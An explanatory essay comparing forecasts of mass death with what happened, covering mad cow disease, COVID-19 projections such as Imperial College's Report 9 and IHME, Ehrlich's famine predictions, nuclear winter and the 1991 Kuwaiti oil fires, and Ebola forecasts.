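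Some critics doubted the large figures from the start. In the *Spectator*, Pattinson (1998) compared them to the AIDS warnings of the 1980s and recalled a 1987 newspaper headline predicting a million dead by 2000. Newby and Thomas accused the government's advisers of saying it was "too soon to know" while mentioning hundreds of thousands of victims, and of dismissing anyone who offered a lower number. Valleron and his colleagues replied to them that "To be right too early is to be wrong," although their own forecast was low.

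Anderson later defended the range from 2000 by saying nobody had known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear. "I think in a normal world we wouldn't have published," he told Prospect, but some people at the time feared millions of deaths, so 136,000 seemed almost reassuring.

Ferguson's team estimated that eating beef would cause between 50 and 50,000 deaths, with best estimates mostly in the hundreds. A higher figure, 150,000, applied only if an epidemic was spreading among sheep. In 2020, when his COVID-19 projections influenced the British lockdown, opponents wrongly accused him of having predicted 150,000 deaths from mad cow disease.

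## Was COVID-19 the pandemic that had been forecast?

COVID-19 broadly matched the forecasts. From about 1990, scientists warned that a new virus could spread around the world by air travel and kill large numbers of people. But most of them expected influenza, and nobody could say when the pandemic would come. COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019 and led to about 22 million excess deaths over the next four years.

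The most famous projection, of 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, assumed that nobody would try to avoid the virus. Many early forecasts of what would really happen were too low.

### What scientists had foreseen

Around 1990 the virologist Stephen Morse coined the term "emerging viruses". Morse and others thought that growing cities, a changing climate and contact with animals could expose people to microbes new to humans. Trade, air travel and refugees would then spread them, according to Henig's *Why weren’t we ready for this virus?* (2020). Henig, a journalist, published a book about these warnings in 1993 and, like most of her sources, told audiences that the next pandemic would probably be influenza. She now suspects that naming influenza made the danger easy to dismiss, because people catch flu every year and there is a vaccine.

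A coronavirus pandemic was also a known possibility after SARS, and in 2012 doctors identified a related disease, MERS, in the Middle East. In 2018 WHO listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that most needed research, along with "Disease X", its name for a disease not yet discovered.

Few people expected a coronavirus that would spread so easily before people felt ill. This early spread made isolating patients, which had stopped SARS, much less effective. Suppose, close to later estimates for COVID-19, that each case infects 2.4 others and half of infections come from people without symptoms. Even if 80 per cent of patients are isolated as soon as they fall ill, the reproduction number drops only to 1.44, so the outbreak keeps growing.

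### The argument for ignoring the warnings

In 2014 the science writer Orent urged readers to stop listening to pandemic alarms because so many had come to nothing. She criticized popular books by Laurie Garrett, David Quammen and Nathan Wolfe, fears about SARS and MERS, and Michael Osterholm's prediction that a bird flu pandemic might bring "three years of a given hell". She argued that animal viruses face physical and evolutionary barriers that will probably always stop them from adapting easily to humans. She also thought false alarms drew attention and money away from real emergencies, such as the Ebola epidemic then in West Africa.

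Orent was right that Ebola would not start to spread through the air. But when she listed failed predictions, she left out AIDS, which is caused by an animal virus that adapted to humans and had killed more than 30 million people by the time she wrote. The period she chose, from 1976 to 2014, was also too short to show much. Since 1918, three influenza pandemics had each killed at least a million people. If such pandemics strike at random about three times a century, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance of having none in any given 38 years. Most animal viruses may well fail to adapt to humans, but one that succeeds every few decades is enough to cause pandemics at that rate.

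Henig thinks the same near misses left rich countries complacent. SARS had mostly stayed in Asia, MERS in the Middle East and Ebola in West Africa, so people elsewhere could blame the outbreaks on habits they didn't share, such as riding camels or eating monkeys.

### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). Usually called Report 9, it became the best-known projection of the pandemic. The group adapted a simulation it had built for pandemic influenza, in which the virus spread between simulated people in households, schools and workplaces modelled on census data. About a third of infections in the model happened at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere.

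| Input | Value in Report 9 |
|---|---|
| Reproduction number at the start (R0) | 2.4 (also tested from 2.0 to 2.6) |
| Time from infection to symptoms | 5.1 days |
| Start of infectiousness in people who become ill | 12 hours before symptoms |
| Average time from one infection to the next | 6.5 days |
| Share of infected people who die | 0.9% (range 0.4–1.4%) |
| Share of infected people who need a hospital bed | 4.4% |
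| Share of hospital patients who need critical care | 30% |
| Share of critical care patients who die | 50% |

In the simulation, if nobody changed their behaviour, 81 per cent of people would catch the virus and deaths would peak after about three months. Simple multiplication gives nearly the same death toll. If 81 per cent of Britain's roughly 65 million people caught the virus and 0.9 per cent of those infected died, there would be about 475,000 deaths, compared with 510,000 in the simulation. Critics later attacked the quality of the computer code, but the projected death toll depended mainly on the inputs. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files behind the British tables and a certificate that the tables could be reproduced. This shows that the program produces those numbers but doesn't test the assumptions.

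Changing R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 raised the projected number of British deaths from 410,000 to 550,000. The death rate was a much larger source of uncertainty. If deaths rise in proportion to it, the range of 0.4 to 1.4 per cent gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths, but the report did not include that range with its estimate of 510,000.

Ferguson's team called this scenario "unlikely" and expected people to change their behaviour even if governments did nothing. The figure left out the extra deaths that would occur once hospitals were full, so it wasn't a worst case either, even though the model projected peak demand for critical care beds at more than 30 times the supply. It was a scenario projection, like the CDC's projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases.

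Report 9 then modelled two kinds of response. Mitigation would slow the epidemic for a few months by isolating patients, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. Suppression would aim to push the reproduction number below 1 with distancing for everyone, reimposed whenever critical care cases rose. The outcomes in the table are for the whole United Kingdom, but Report 9 left out Northern Ireland, which has about 3 per cent of the UK population.

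| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projection if nothing changed | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Projection with the best mitigation | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Projections with suppression, over two years | 5,600–120,000 | none given |
| Deaths recorded by the end of 2020 | 75,346 | 336,802 |
| Excess deaths, 2020 and 2021 | about 150,000 | about 930,000 |
| Deaths recorded by March 2022 | over 160,000 | nearly 1 million |

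The projected 510,000 deaths are almost seven times the number of COVID-19 deaths recorded in Britain in 2020, when most of the projected deaths would have occurred. That ratio doesn't measure the model's error, because schools, shops and offices had closed and people were avoiding one another. How many deaths those restrictions averted is disputed.

It is fairer to judge the Imperial group's projections by their inputs. By October 2020 the group had raised its estimate of the British death rate to 1.18 per cent of infected people, a figure that Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) use in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The original estimate of 0.9 per cent was therefore probably a little low. Nearly a million Americans died in two years despite restrictions, widespread caution and, from 2021, vaccines, so 2.2 million deaths with none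 of these is believable, although nobody can prove it.

The suppression figures are easier to compare with events, because Britain did adopt measures of this kind. With an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 projected between 8,700 and 53,000 deaths over two years for the packages that included closing schools. The actual count passed 53,000 in less than a year. By March 2022 it had also passed 120,000, the highest total in any suppression scenario. Britain hadn't followed the model's rules for reimposing restrictions, and more contagious variants had arrived, though vaccines had reduced deaths. The report's projections for suppression were too optimistic, even though it is remembered as an exaggeration.

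### The forecasts that were too low

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports five surveys of specialists in modelling infectious disease. Between 16 March and 4 May 2020, the specialists predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Their combined central forecasts ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, well below the 336,802 deaths recorded. They did recognise how uncertain they were. Their ranges all included the true figure, and on 16 March they gave a 45 per cent chance to more than 250,000 deaths. But ranges this wide would have been little help in planning hospitals, since the one from 16 March began at 6,000 and the one from two weeks later reached 1.7 million.

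British experts and the public both underestimated how many people would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and both were too confident in their forecasts. In April that year, Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians and modellers, and 2,086 members of the public. The experts' median forecast was 30,000 British deaths by the end of the year, and the public's was 20,000. The true figure was 75,346. Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true figure, but only 36 per cent of the experts' ranges and 10 per cent of the public's did.

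The public overestimated how deadly the virus was, expecting it to kill 40 of every 1,000 infected people in Britain, when the later estimate was about 12. But they underestimated how many people would be infected. Their median forecast was 250,000, and the true number was probably over six million. In a German survey in mid-March, the median forecast of deaths for the whole year proved too low within 16 days.

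The White House relied heavily on forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. On 26 March, IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020) predicted 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000, provided people kept strictly to social distancing. IHME also forecast that the first wave could be over in June.

IHME's model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths. It predicted a peak of 2,271 deaths on 15 April, according to Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020). Deaths peaked at about that level in the second half of April but fell far more slowly than they had risen. Bregman and Langmuir made the same mistake with AIDS in 1990, assuming that the decline would mirror the rise.

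In April IHME cut its forecast to 60,000 deaths, which the country passed before the month was over. In early May, as states lifted their restrictions, it raised the forecast to 134,475 by 4 August, with a range of 95,092 to 242,890, as Dyer reported in *Covid-19*. The death count was about 150,000 in late July and 170,194 by 17 August, according to the Georgia Emergency Management Agency's *Situation Report #151* (2020). Deaths at the end of the four months were therefore nearly twice IHME's first estimate, though still just inside its range. Some of the gap arose because Americans did not keep up the distancing that the forecast assumed, but that can't excuse the forecast of 60,000, which was wrong within weeks.

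Other predictions were lower still. According to The Incidental Economist's *One Million Dead*, Richard Epstein, a law professor at the Hoover Institution, wrote in March 2020 that 5,000 Americans would die, then said he had meant 50,000. The bloggers' own forecast was higher, and readers mocked it as alarmist, but it was also much too low.

### Did COVID-19 forecasting fail?

In June 2020 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two statisticians argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) that forecasters had mostly erred by predicting too much. They pointed out that New York had prepared for a need of up to 140,000 hospital beds, but had only 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 10 April, when demand for intensive care was starting to fall. They blamed unreliable early data, models in which everybody mixes with everybody else, and equations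 that turn a small error in the growth rate into a huge one in the result. They also suspected that extreme forecasts were more likely to be published.

The Tennessee example is stronger evidence against the models than the one from New York, where the governor had closed most businesses after the early projections. One Friday in April, a model projected that Tennessee would need about 15,500 hospital beds. By the following Monday, the projection had fallen to 1,232. No restriction could have reduced the need that much over a weekend, so the first figure must have been a modelling error.

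Critics most often cited a projection for Georgia. On 24 April, three days before the state planned to let more businesses open, Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020) projected more than 23,000 deaths even if the state eased its rules in stages over the next four weeks. Ioannidis and his co-authors compared this with the 896 deaths within a month of reopening, which makes the projection look 26 times too high.

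They had the wrong date. The projection was for deaths by August, as 11Alive's *COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia* reported, and the modellers expected the new wave to take two to three months to build. Turgay Ayer, who helped design the model, told WSB-TV there could be "as many as 20,000 deaths by the end of August". Georgia had recorded 5,632 deaths by 31 August, according to 11Alive's *Coronavirus in Georgia*.

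| Comparison | Projected deaths | Recorded deaths | Projected ÷ recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis and colleagues, one month after reopening | 23,000 | 896 | 26 |
| Same projection, by 31 August 2020 | 23,000 | 5,632 | 4.1 |

The projection was still four times too high. Georgia reopened sooner than the scenario assumed, so an unmet condition can't explain the error. People probably stayed more careful than the model assumed. The same model projected about 2,000 deaths if the state kept its restrictions until July.

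The paper's account of earlier failed forecasts was also careless. Its first version said that modellers had predicted up to 150,000 British deaths from foot-and-mouth disease, which affects farm animals. In a longer version, Ioannidis and colleagues corrected this to mad cow disease, but didn't mention that the figure applied only if there was an epidemic among sheep.

The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. He agreed that IHME's model had many problems, but thought it unfair to treat it as typical of serious work. He also pointed out that the paper left out a failed forecast by its lead author. On 9 April Ioannidis had said that, on the limited data available, COVID-19 would probably cause "fewer than 40,000 deaths this season in the USA". The US death count passed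 40,000 ten days later.

An even lower figure often held against Ioannidis was a scenario, not a forecast. In a March article, he calculated that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1 per cent of the population caught the virus and 0.3 per cent of those infected died. Ioannidis and colleagues later explained that he had set this beside another scenario with 50 million deaths to show how badly the world needed data. They are right, and the longer paper admits that forecasts by one of its authors had failed. But critics who want readers to notice the conditions attached to their own scenarios should also notice those attached to Report 9's. Their paper rightly objected that the Imperial model assumed restrictions could cut deaths from 510,000 to 20,000, which means that Report 9's lower figure was too low.

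Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, thought both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, because no single number can describe a pandemic's likely toll. Their argument rests on Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, who studied 72 large epidemics from the past 2,500 years. Among the largest, the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people falls roughly in proportion to

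x^(−α)

where α is less than 1. If α were 0.5, an epidemic ten times as deadly would be only about three times as rare. The average toll would then depend almost entirely on the few worst epidemics, so it would jump each time a new record was set and would be a poor guide to the next one. Taleb's team concluded that governments should plan for the extremes and act early, while action is still cheap.

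Ioannidis and his co-authors objected that the 72 epidemics were only the ones chroniclers had noticed. AIDS is the earliest epidemic on the list to have started in sub-Saharan Africa. Taleb and colleagues answered that α stayed below 1 even when they used random selections of 30 epidemics from the list. That shows the result doesn't depend on a few cases, but sampling from the list can't correct for epidemics missing from it. If only small outbreaks are missing, that would matter little, since the argument concerns only the largest epidemics.

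The harder question for Taleb's side is how extreme an event to prepare for. Ioannidis and colleagues pointed out that possible events include some with a chance of one in a thousand, others with a chance of one in a million and so on, with no single worst case. Precautions can also have extreme outcomes. Ioannidis and colleagues cited a projection that long lockdowns could cause 1.4 million additional deaths from tuberculosis by 2025.

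Taleb's team also argued against judging a warning by its accuracy if people acted on it. Their example was Anthony Fauci's statement in June 2020 that the United States could reach 100,000 infections a day, which they read as a description of what would happen without action. By early November, the country had more than 100,000 confirmed cases a day.

### Forecasts for the next four weeks

From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub at the University of Massachusetts collected weekly predictions from more than 100 models, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. These predictions covered the next few weeks, while the Scenario Modeling Hub produced projections for months ahead under stated assumptions.

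Short-term forecasts of COVID-19 cases were often poor as well. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* examined 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made by 24 teams for one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts were least reliable when cases were climbing and hospitals most needed them. During the rises in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges meant to contain the true number 95 per cent of the time did so less than half the time.

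According to *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two-thirds of the models predicted cases no better than assuming that next month would look like this week. A third did no better than a straight line drawn through recent counts. Forecasts that combined many models did best in the first study but had no advantage in the second. This may be partly because the first study also scored the ranges forecasters gave, while the second measured only how far the predicted number was from the outcome.

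Deaths were easier to predict than cases, probably because most people who will die in the next two or three weeks are already infected. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* notes that in studies from Germany, Poland and Britain, human forecasters tended to beat the models on cases, but combined models beat the humans on deaths.

### How many people died

Excess deaths are the best measure of the pandemic's full death toll. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (May 2022) gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for 2020 and 2021. The newest estimate, in WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), is 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, including 10.4 million in 2021, the worst year. That total is about three times the 7 million deaths that countries reported. The new figures imply about 14 million for 2020 and 2021, slightly below WHO's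 2022 estimate but within its range.

The death toll is nearly 0.3 per cent of the world's population. That is about four times the share who died in the 1957 influenza pandemic, but at most about a quarter of the share who died in the 1918–19 pandemic.

Even in 2021, only 17.9 per cent more people died worldwide than expected. No state collapsed because of the virus. World cereal harvests grew in 2020 and 2021, although more people went hungry because they had lost their incomes. Societies kept functioning partly because the virus mostly spared people of working age. Report 9 estimated that it killed 9.3 per cent of infected people aged 80 or over and 0.03 per cent of those in their twenties.

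## How did forecasts of mass famine and nuclear winter compare with events?

In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed about three million people in that decade. The prediction of a nuclear winter is untested because there has been no large nuclear war. But in 1991 some of the scientists who made it predicted that burning oil wells in Kuwait could ruin harvests in South Asia, and they were wrong.

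### The famine forecasts

Ehrlich made his prediction at the start of *The Population Bomb*, which became a bestseller. "Hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death," he wrote, whatever emergency programmes governments began. He added that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", a line quoted by Dixon (2017), in *#EarthDay2017 Are We Prepared for Overpopulation?*

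A year earlier the brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, had published *Famine 1975!*, in which they predicted that by the mid-1970s the hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could spare. They proposed that Americans sort those countries as army doctors sort the wounded, and send nothing to those they judged beyond saving, including India, Egypt and Haiti. Ehrlich endorsed the proposal.

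There were good reasons for alarm. The Indian monsoon had failed in 1965 and 1966, and India was relying on huge shipments of American wheat. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years.

The table gives rough sums of the usual estimates for individual famines. The figure for the 1960s includes deaths in China in 1959.

| Decade | World population at the start | Food supply per person per day at the start | Famine deaths | Deadliest famines |
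|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.0 billion | 2,200 kcal | 15–45 million | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | 3.7 billion | 2,400 kcal | about 3 million | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| 1980s | 4.4 billion | 2,500 kcal | 1–1.5 million | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 5.3 billion | 2,600 kcal | 1–3 million | North Korea, Somalia, Sudan |

Even if "hundreds of millions" meant only 200 million, Ehrlich's forecast was more than sixty times too high. That many extra deaths would have raised the world death rate by about 5 per 1,000 people a year, but the rate fell from about 12 per 1,000 in 1970 to about 10 in 1980.

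The Paddocks were just as wrong about India, whose population has nearly tripled since they wrote, and Egypt, whose population has more than tripled. Haiti is the only one of the three where hunger is still severe. About half its people are short of food, though armed gangs are a major cause.

### Why there was enough food

The largest change was in the crops. Nitrogen fertiliser can raise yields, but it made traditional wheat so tall and heavy that the stalks fell over. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, working in Mexico, bred short, stiff-stemmed varieties that could carry more grain. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice. India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The harvest now exceeds 110 million tonnes.

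The new varieties needed irrigation and a lot of fertiliser. World use of nitrogen fertiliser has grown about ninefold since the early 1960s. World cereal production has increased about 2.6 times since 1968, while population has increased about 2.4 times. Most of the extra grain came from higher yields rather than new farmland.

Countries that could not grow enough food imported the rest. The Paddocks asked whether Egypt could feed itself, but Egypt is one of the world's largest wheat importers, and its ability to pay for imports turned out to matter more.

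Falling birth rates helped later, dropping from an average of about five children per woman in the late 1960s to a little over two now. But the world still gained roughly 750 million people in the 1970s, so slower growth can't explain why the famines did not happen when predicted. Planetizen's *Whatever Happened to the Population Bomb?* quotes Stewart Brand, a former disciple of Ehrlich, who credits urbanisation and "people getting out of poverty all over the world". His explanation fits the long-run fall in births better than it fits the 1970s.

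### The famines that did occur

The worst famine of the twentieth century was already over when Ehrlich wrote, though few people outside China knew how bad it had been. In the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's government forced peasants into communes, and local officials reported exaggerated harvests. The state took grain based on those reports and kept exporting some of it while tens of millions starved.

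Politics was also a main cause of most of the famines that followed. Nigeria's government blockaded the breakaway region of Biafra until 1970. In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and forced people to grow rice that the state then took. In the early 1970s Ethiopia's imperial government hid a famine in the province of Wollo. A decade later the military government that had overthrown it kept food from rebel areas during a drought.

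Bangladesh had a famine in 1974 even though, by the economist Amartya Sen's figures, it had more food per person that year than in the years just before and after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice soared, so they could not afford the food that existed. Sen argued from cases like this that famine often happens because people lose the ability to obtain food, rather than because there is too little of it. If he is right, comparing population with harvests was a poor way to forecast famine. Famine can still occur when there is enough food for everyone. In the 2020s, monitors have confirmed famine in Sudan and Gaza, both during wars.

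### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich's book opens with an unconditional forecast, which proved wrong. It even ruled out the possibility that emergency programmes might work. *Population Bomb* (2015), a blog post about a New York Times report on the book, defends Ehrlich by saying he clearly stated that his scenarios were not predictions. This is true of three imagined futures later in the book. Another passage, quoted by the conservative Christian group American Vision, is conditional. If the pessimists were right, Ehrlich wrote, massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's".

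In 1990 Ehrlich and Anne Ehrlich, his wife and co-author, counted deaths more broadly, writing that at least 200 million people, mostly children, had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968. This figure is plausible, because about 17 million children under five died each year around 1970, and poor nutrition may have contributed to nearly half of those deaths. Spread evenly over 22 years, though, 200 million deaths is about 90 million per decade. Children had also been dying this way in even greater proportions before 1968, so these deaths could not produce the rise in the death rate that Ehrlich had predicted.

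In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, Ehrlich said the green revolution, the spread of the new crops, had been "more successful than we expected". The book's warning of famine can't explain that success, because India had bought its seed two years before publication. The book may have drawn attention to family planning, but Ehrlich's proposals went well beyond contraception. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objects to a posthumous tribute that called him a visionary without mentioning that he had wanted America to help India sterilise men by force.

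In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), the Ehrlichs argued that the danger had only been postponed. They called the original book's basic message "even more important today than it was forty years ago" and thought its most serious flaw was too much optimism. Borlaug had also said, when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, that the new crops had given humanity a breathing space and that population growth still had to slow. It has since slowed to less than 1 per cent a year. Depleted groundwater and a hotter climate could still cut harvests badly. But Dixon points out that later editions of *The Population Bomb* had already moved the famines to the 1980s. If the date keeps moving, events can't show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

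### Smoke over burning cities

In 1983 Ehrlich was lead author of a paper in *Science* on how nuclear war would affect living things. It accompanied *Nuclear winter*, a paper on the effects on climate by Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues. They calculated that smoke from burning cities, along with dust, could cut average light levels to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C.

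How long smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot that gets there can stay for years and spread around the world. Black soot also absorbs sunlight, which cools the ground below and warms the air around the soot. The warmed air carries the smoke higher, a process called self-lofting.

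The amount of smoke comes from a simple multiplication:

smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes smoke

The main case in Sagan's *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) is a war with 5,000 megatons of explosions. It assumes that fires in 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities burn 10 grams of material per square centimetre and that 1.1 per cent of this becomes smoke, producing 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn less intensely, at 1.5 grams per square centimetre, but 3.6 per cent becomes smoke, adding 124 million tonnes.

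Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at very roughly 100 million tonnes. The total of 137 million tonnes exceeds that threshold, but would not if the suburbs contained half as much fuel. He also thought a few hundred explosions over cities might be enough to cause severe effects.

Sagan expected the resulting famine to reach countries far from the war, because many depended on imported grain and cooling of 12 to 15 °C would by itself eliminate American wheat and maize. He warned that his calculations could not be "assured prognostications". The model had only one dimension, height, and ignored the winds that would carry heat in from the oceans. He guessed that including them would reduce the cooling by about 30 per cent. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which became known as nuclear autumn, though it could still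 have devastated crops.

All of this is a scenario projection, so the absence of a nuclear winter since 1983 says nothing about whether it was right.

### The Kuwaiti oil fires

The nearest thing to a test came during the Gulf War, when Iraqi troops occupying Kuwait began to set fire to its oil wells. On 22 January 1991 Sagan said on American television that the net effects would be "very similar" to those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption led to failed harvests in Europe and North America. According to Zimmer (1992) in Discover magazine, Sagan thought this seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia. The particular fear was that smoke would cool the Tibetan plateau and shut off the monsoon.

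The chemist John Birks, another originator of the nuclear winter theory, said that significant climatic effects would follow only if 300 to 500 pressurised wells burned (Roylance, 1991, *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*). Those fires would consume two million barrels of oil a day and release a million tonnes of soot in a month.

Other scientists were much less worried. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist in California, expected most of the smoke to rise only about three kilometres, and British and German teams predicted local cooling with no effect on the monsoon. In February the atmospheric chemist Sherwood Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that most scientists did not expect worldwide effects (*Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*).

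The fires more than met Birks's condition. The Iraqis ignited about 610 wells and other installations. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June, when about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning each day. Hobbs and Radke reported the results in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*.

| | Predicted | Measured or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Oil burned per day | 2 million barrels (Birks) | 4.6 million barrels |
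| Soot per day | about 33,000 tonnes (Birks) | 3,400 tonnes |
| Soot per barrel | about 17 kg (Birks) | 0.7 kg |
| Height of the smoke | possibly just below the stratosphere (Turco) | never above about 6 km |
| South Asian monsoon | might fail (Sagan) | did not fail |

Smoke from the 1991 Kuwaiti oil fires absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. Torres, Bhartia and Larko (2014), in *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires*, used satellite data to show that smoke sometimes crossed the Sahara and reached the North Atlantic. But Hobbs and Radke judged the global effects insignificant.

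The smoke stayed low partly because the fires were not intense enough to push it through the layers of warm air that commonly sit over the region and stop rising plumes. The oil also burned efficiently, so it made little soot, and salt from underground brine turned some plumes white. Paler smoke absorbs less sunlight, so it warms and rises less. The aircraft detected some smoke rising because of this warming, but not enough to carry it very high. The particles also attracted water, contrary to what Turco and Sagan had assumed, so clouds and rain could remove them within days.

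Firefighters put out the last well on 6 November, much sooner than some experts had expected. This doesn't explain why the forecast failed, because the fires had burned at full strength through the spring. Sagan later admitted in a book that the prediction had been wrong.

Experts who offered reassurance also made mistakes. Larry Flak, an oil engineer, said in the Los Angeles Times article *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded* that Kuwait would lose one to two million barrels a day at worst. He was right about the climate, but the fires were more than twice as large as his worst case.

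Turco told Zimmer that the Kuwait fires were irrelevant to nuclear winter, since they produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full nuclear war. But he had used the same methods for both, and the fires exposed errors in them. Nuclear winter studies assumed that about 6 per cent of burning petroleum would turn into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6 and 2.8 per cent in two burning pools of oil, which they thought were a better guide to a nuclear war than the burning wells. Petroleum supplied about a third of the soot in those studies, so using the measured values would cut the total by roughly a fifth, a significant correction but not enough to overturn the theory. Oil well fires are also a poor model for a burning city, where thousands of fires can merge into a firestorm with a much stronger updraught.

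Later wildfires gave better evidence that self-lofting occurs. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in western Canada entered the lower stratosphere, then rose about ten kilometres more over two months as the sun heated it.

### Where the modelling stands now

Most of the recent climate studies start from an assumed amount of soot in the upper atmosphere, usually 5 million tonnes for a small war between India and Pakistan and 150 million for one between the United States and Russia. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and their colleagues combined such simulations with models of crops and fisheries. They projected that more than five billion people could starve within two years of the larger war if countries stopped trading food.

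The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the smoke rose that high. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with too little fuel to produce a firestorm.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies review for Congress, did not settle the argument. It included no new modelling and no estimate of deaths. The review committee found relatively large uncertainty about the fires and their emissions, and about how societies would respond. Nobody knows how modern buildings burn after a blast has turned them to rubble, or how much soot the rain would remove. The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming that wars would involve tens of thousands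 of warheads or that countries would fire everything they had. It proposed scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads and a single explosion, and asked for different research groups to run the same cases and compare results.

Later work has concentrated on the ozone layer, which hot soot helps to destroy. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, cite simulations in which the smaller war destroys 25 to 40 per cent of the world's ozone. They calculate up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over the following century. The larger war produces fewer skin cancer deaths than no war, because its smoke blocks so much sunlight in the first years. These totals assume that nobody dies in the war or the famine and that people spend as much time outdoors as before, so they isolate the effect of ultraviolet radiation and are not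 forecasts.

Brian Toon, one of Turco's co-authors in 1983, still studies nuclear winter. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of his October 2026 lecture, says that explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people. It says that environmental damage and social breakdown could kill ten times as many, but that these deaths are much harder to predict.

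## Why do forecasts of mass death miss?

Forecasts of mass death have been too low as well as too high. Many miss because of a small error in the growth rate, which compounds week after week. Such errors are hard to avoid because counts are incomplete and people change their behaviour. Officials also have good reason to warn of disasters that probably won't happen, and the highest numbers tend to get the most attention.

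Nadella and colleagues searched medical journals and major news outlets for predictions that scientists made during three outbreaks. They found one prediction for SARS, of 4,432 cases in Canada by June 2003. The true number was 188. They found two for the 2009 swine flu, of 2,000 to 2,500 American cases by June, and put the true number at 100,000. For Ebola in West Africa, they found 17 studies with 35 predictions, which they compared with the recorded deaths.

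| What the Ebola prediction assumed | Predictions | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interventions | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| All interventions in place | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Something else | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 35 | 25 | 10 |

The worst underestimate, for Guinea, was about a ninth of the actual death toll, or 2,256 deaths too low. The worst overestimate, for Liberia, was 96 times the actual toll, or 456,690 deaths too high. The seven predictions that assumed a full response were split almost evenly between overestimates and underestimates, though seven are too few to prove much.

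The SARS and swine flu comparisons are less solid. Choi (2003) made the SARS prediction in *A simple approximate mathematical model*, but the journal accepted the paper on 4 July, after the target date, and published it in October, so it can't have alarmed many people that spring. Nadella's team also overlooked an accurate prediction. Zhou and Yan (2003) fitted an S-shaped curve to cases in Singapore, Hong Kong and Beijing in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Epidemic in Asia*, and their predicted total was close to the outcome. Their task may have been easier, since countries had already reported more than 7,600 of the eventual 8,100 or so cases by mid-May.

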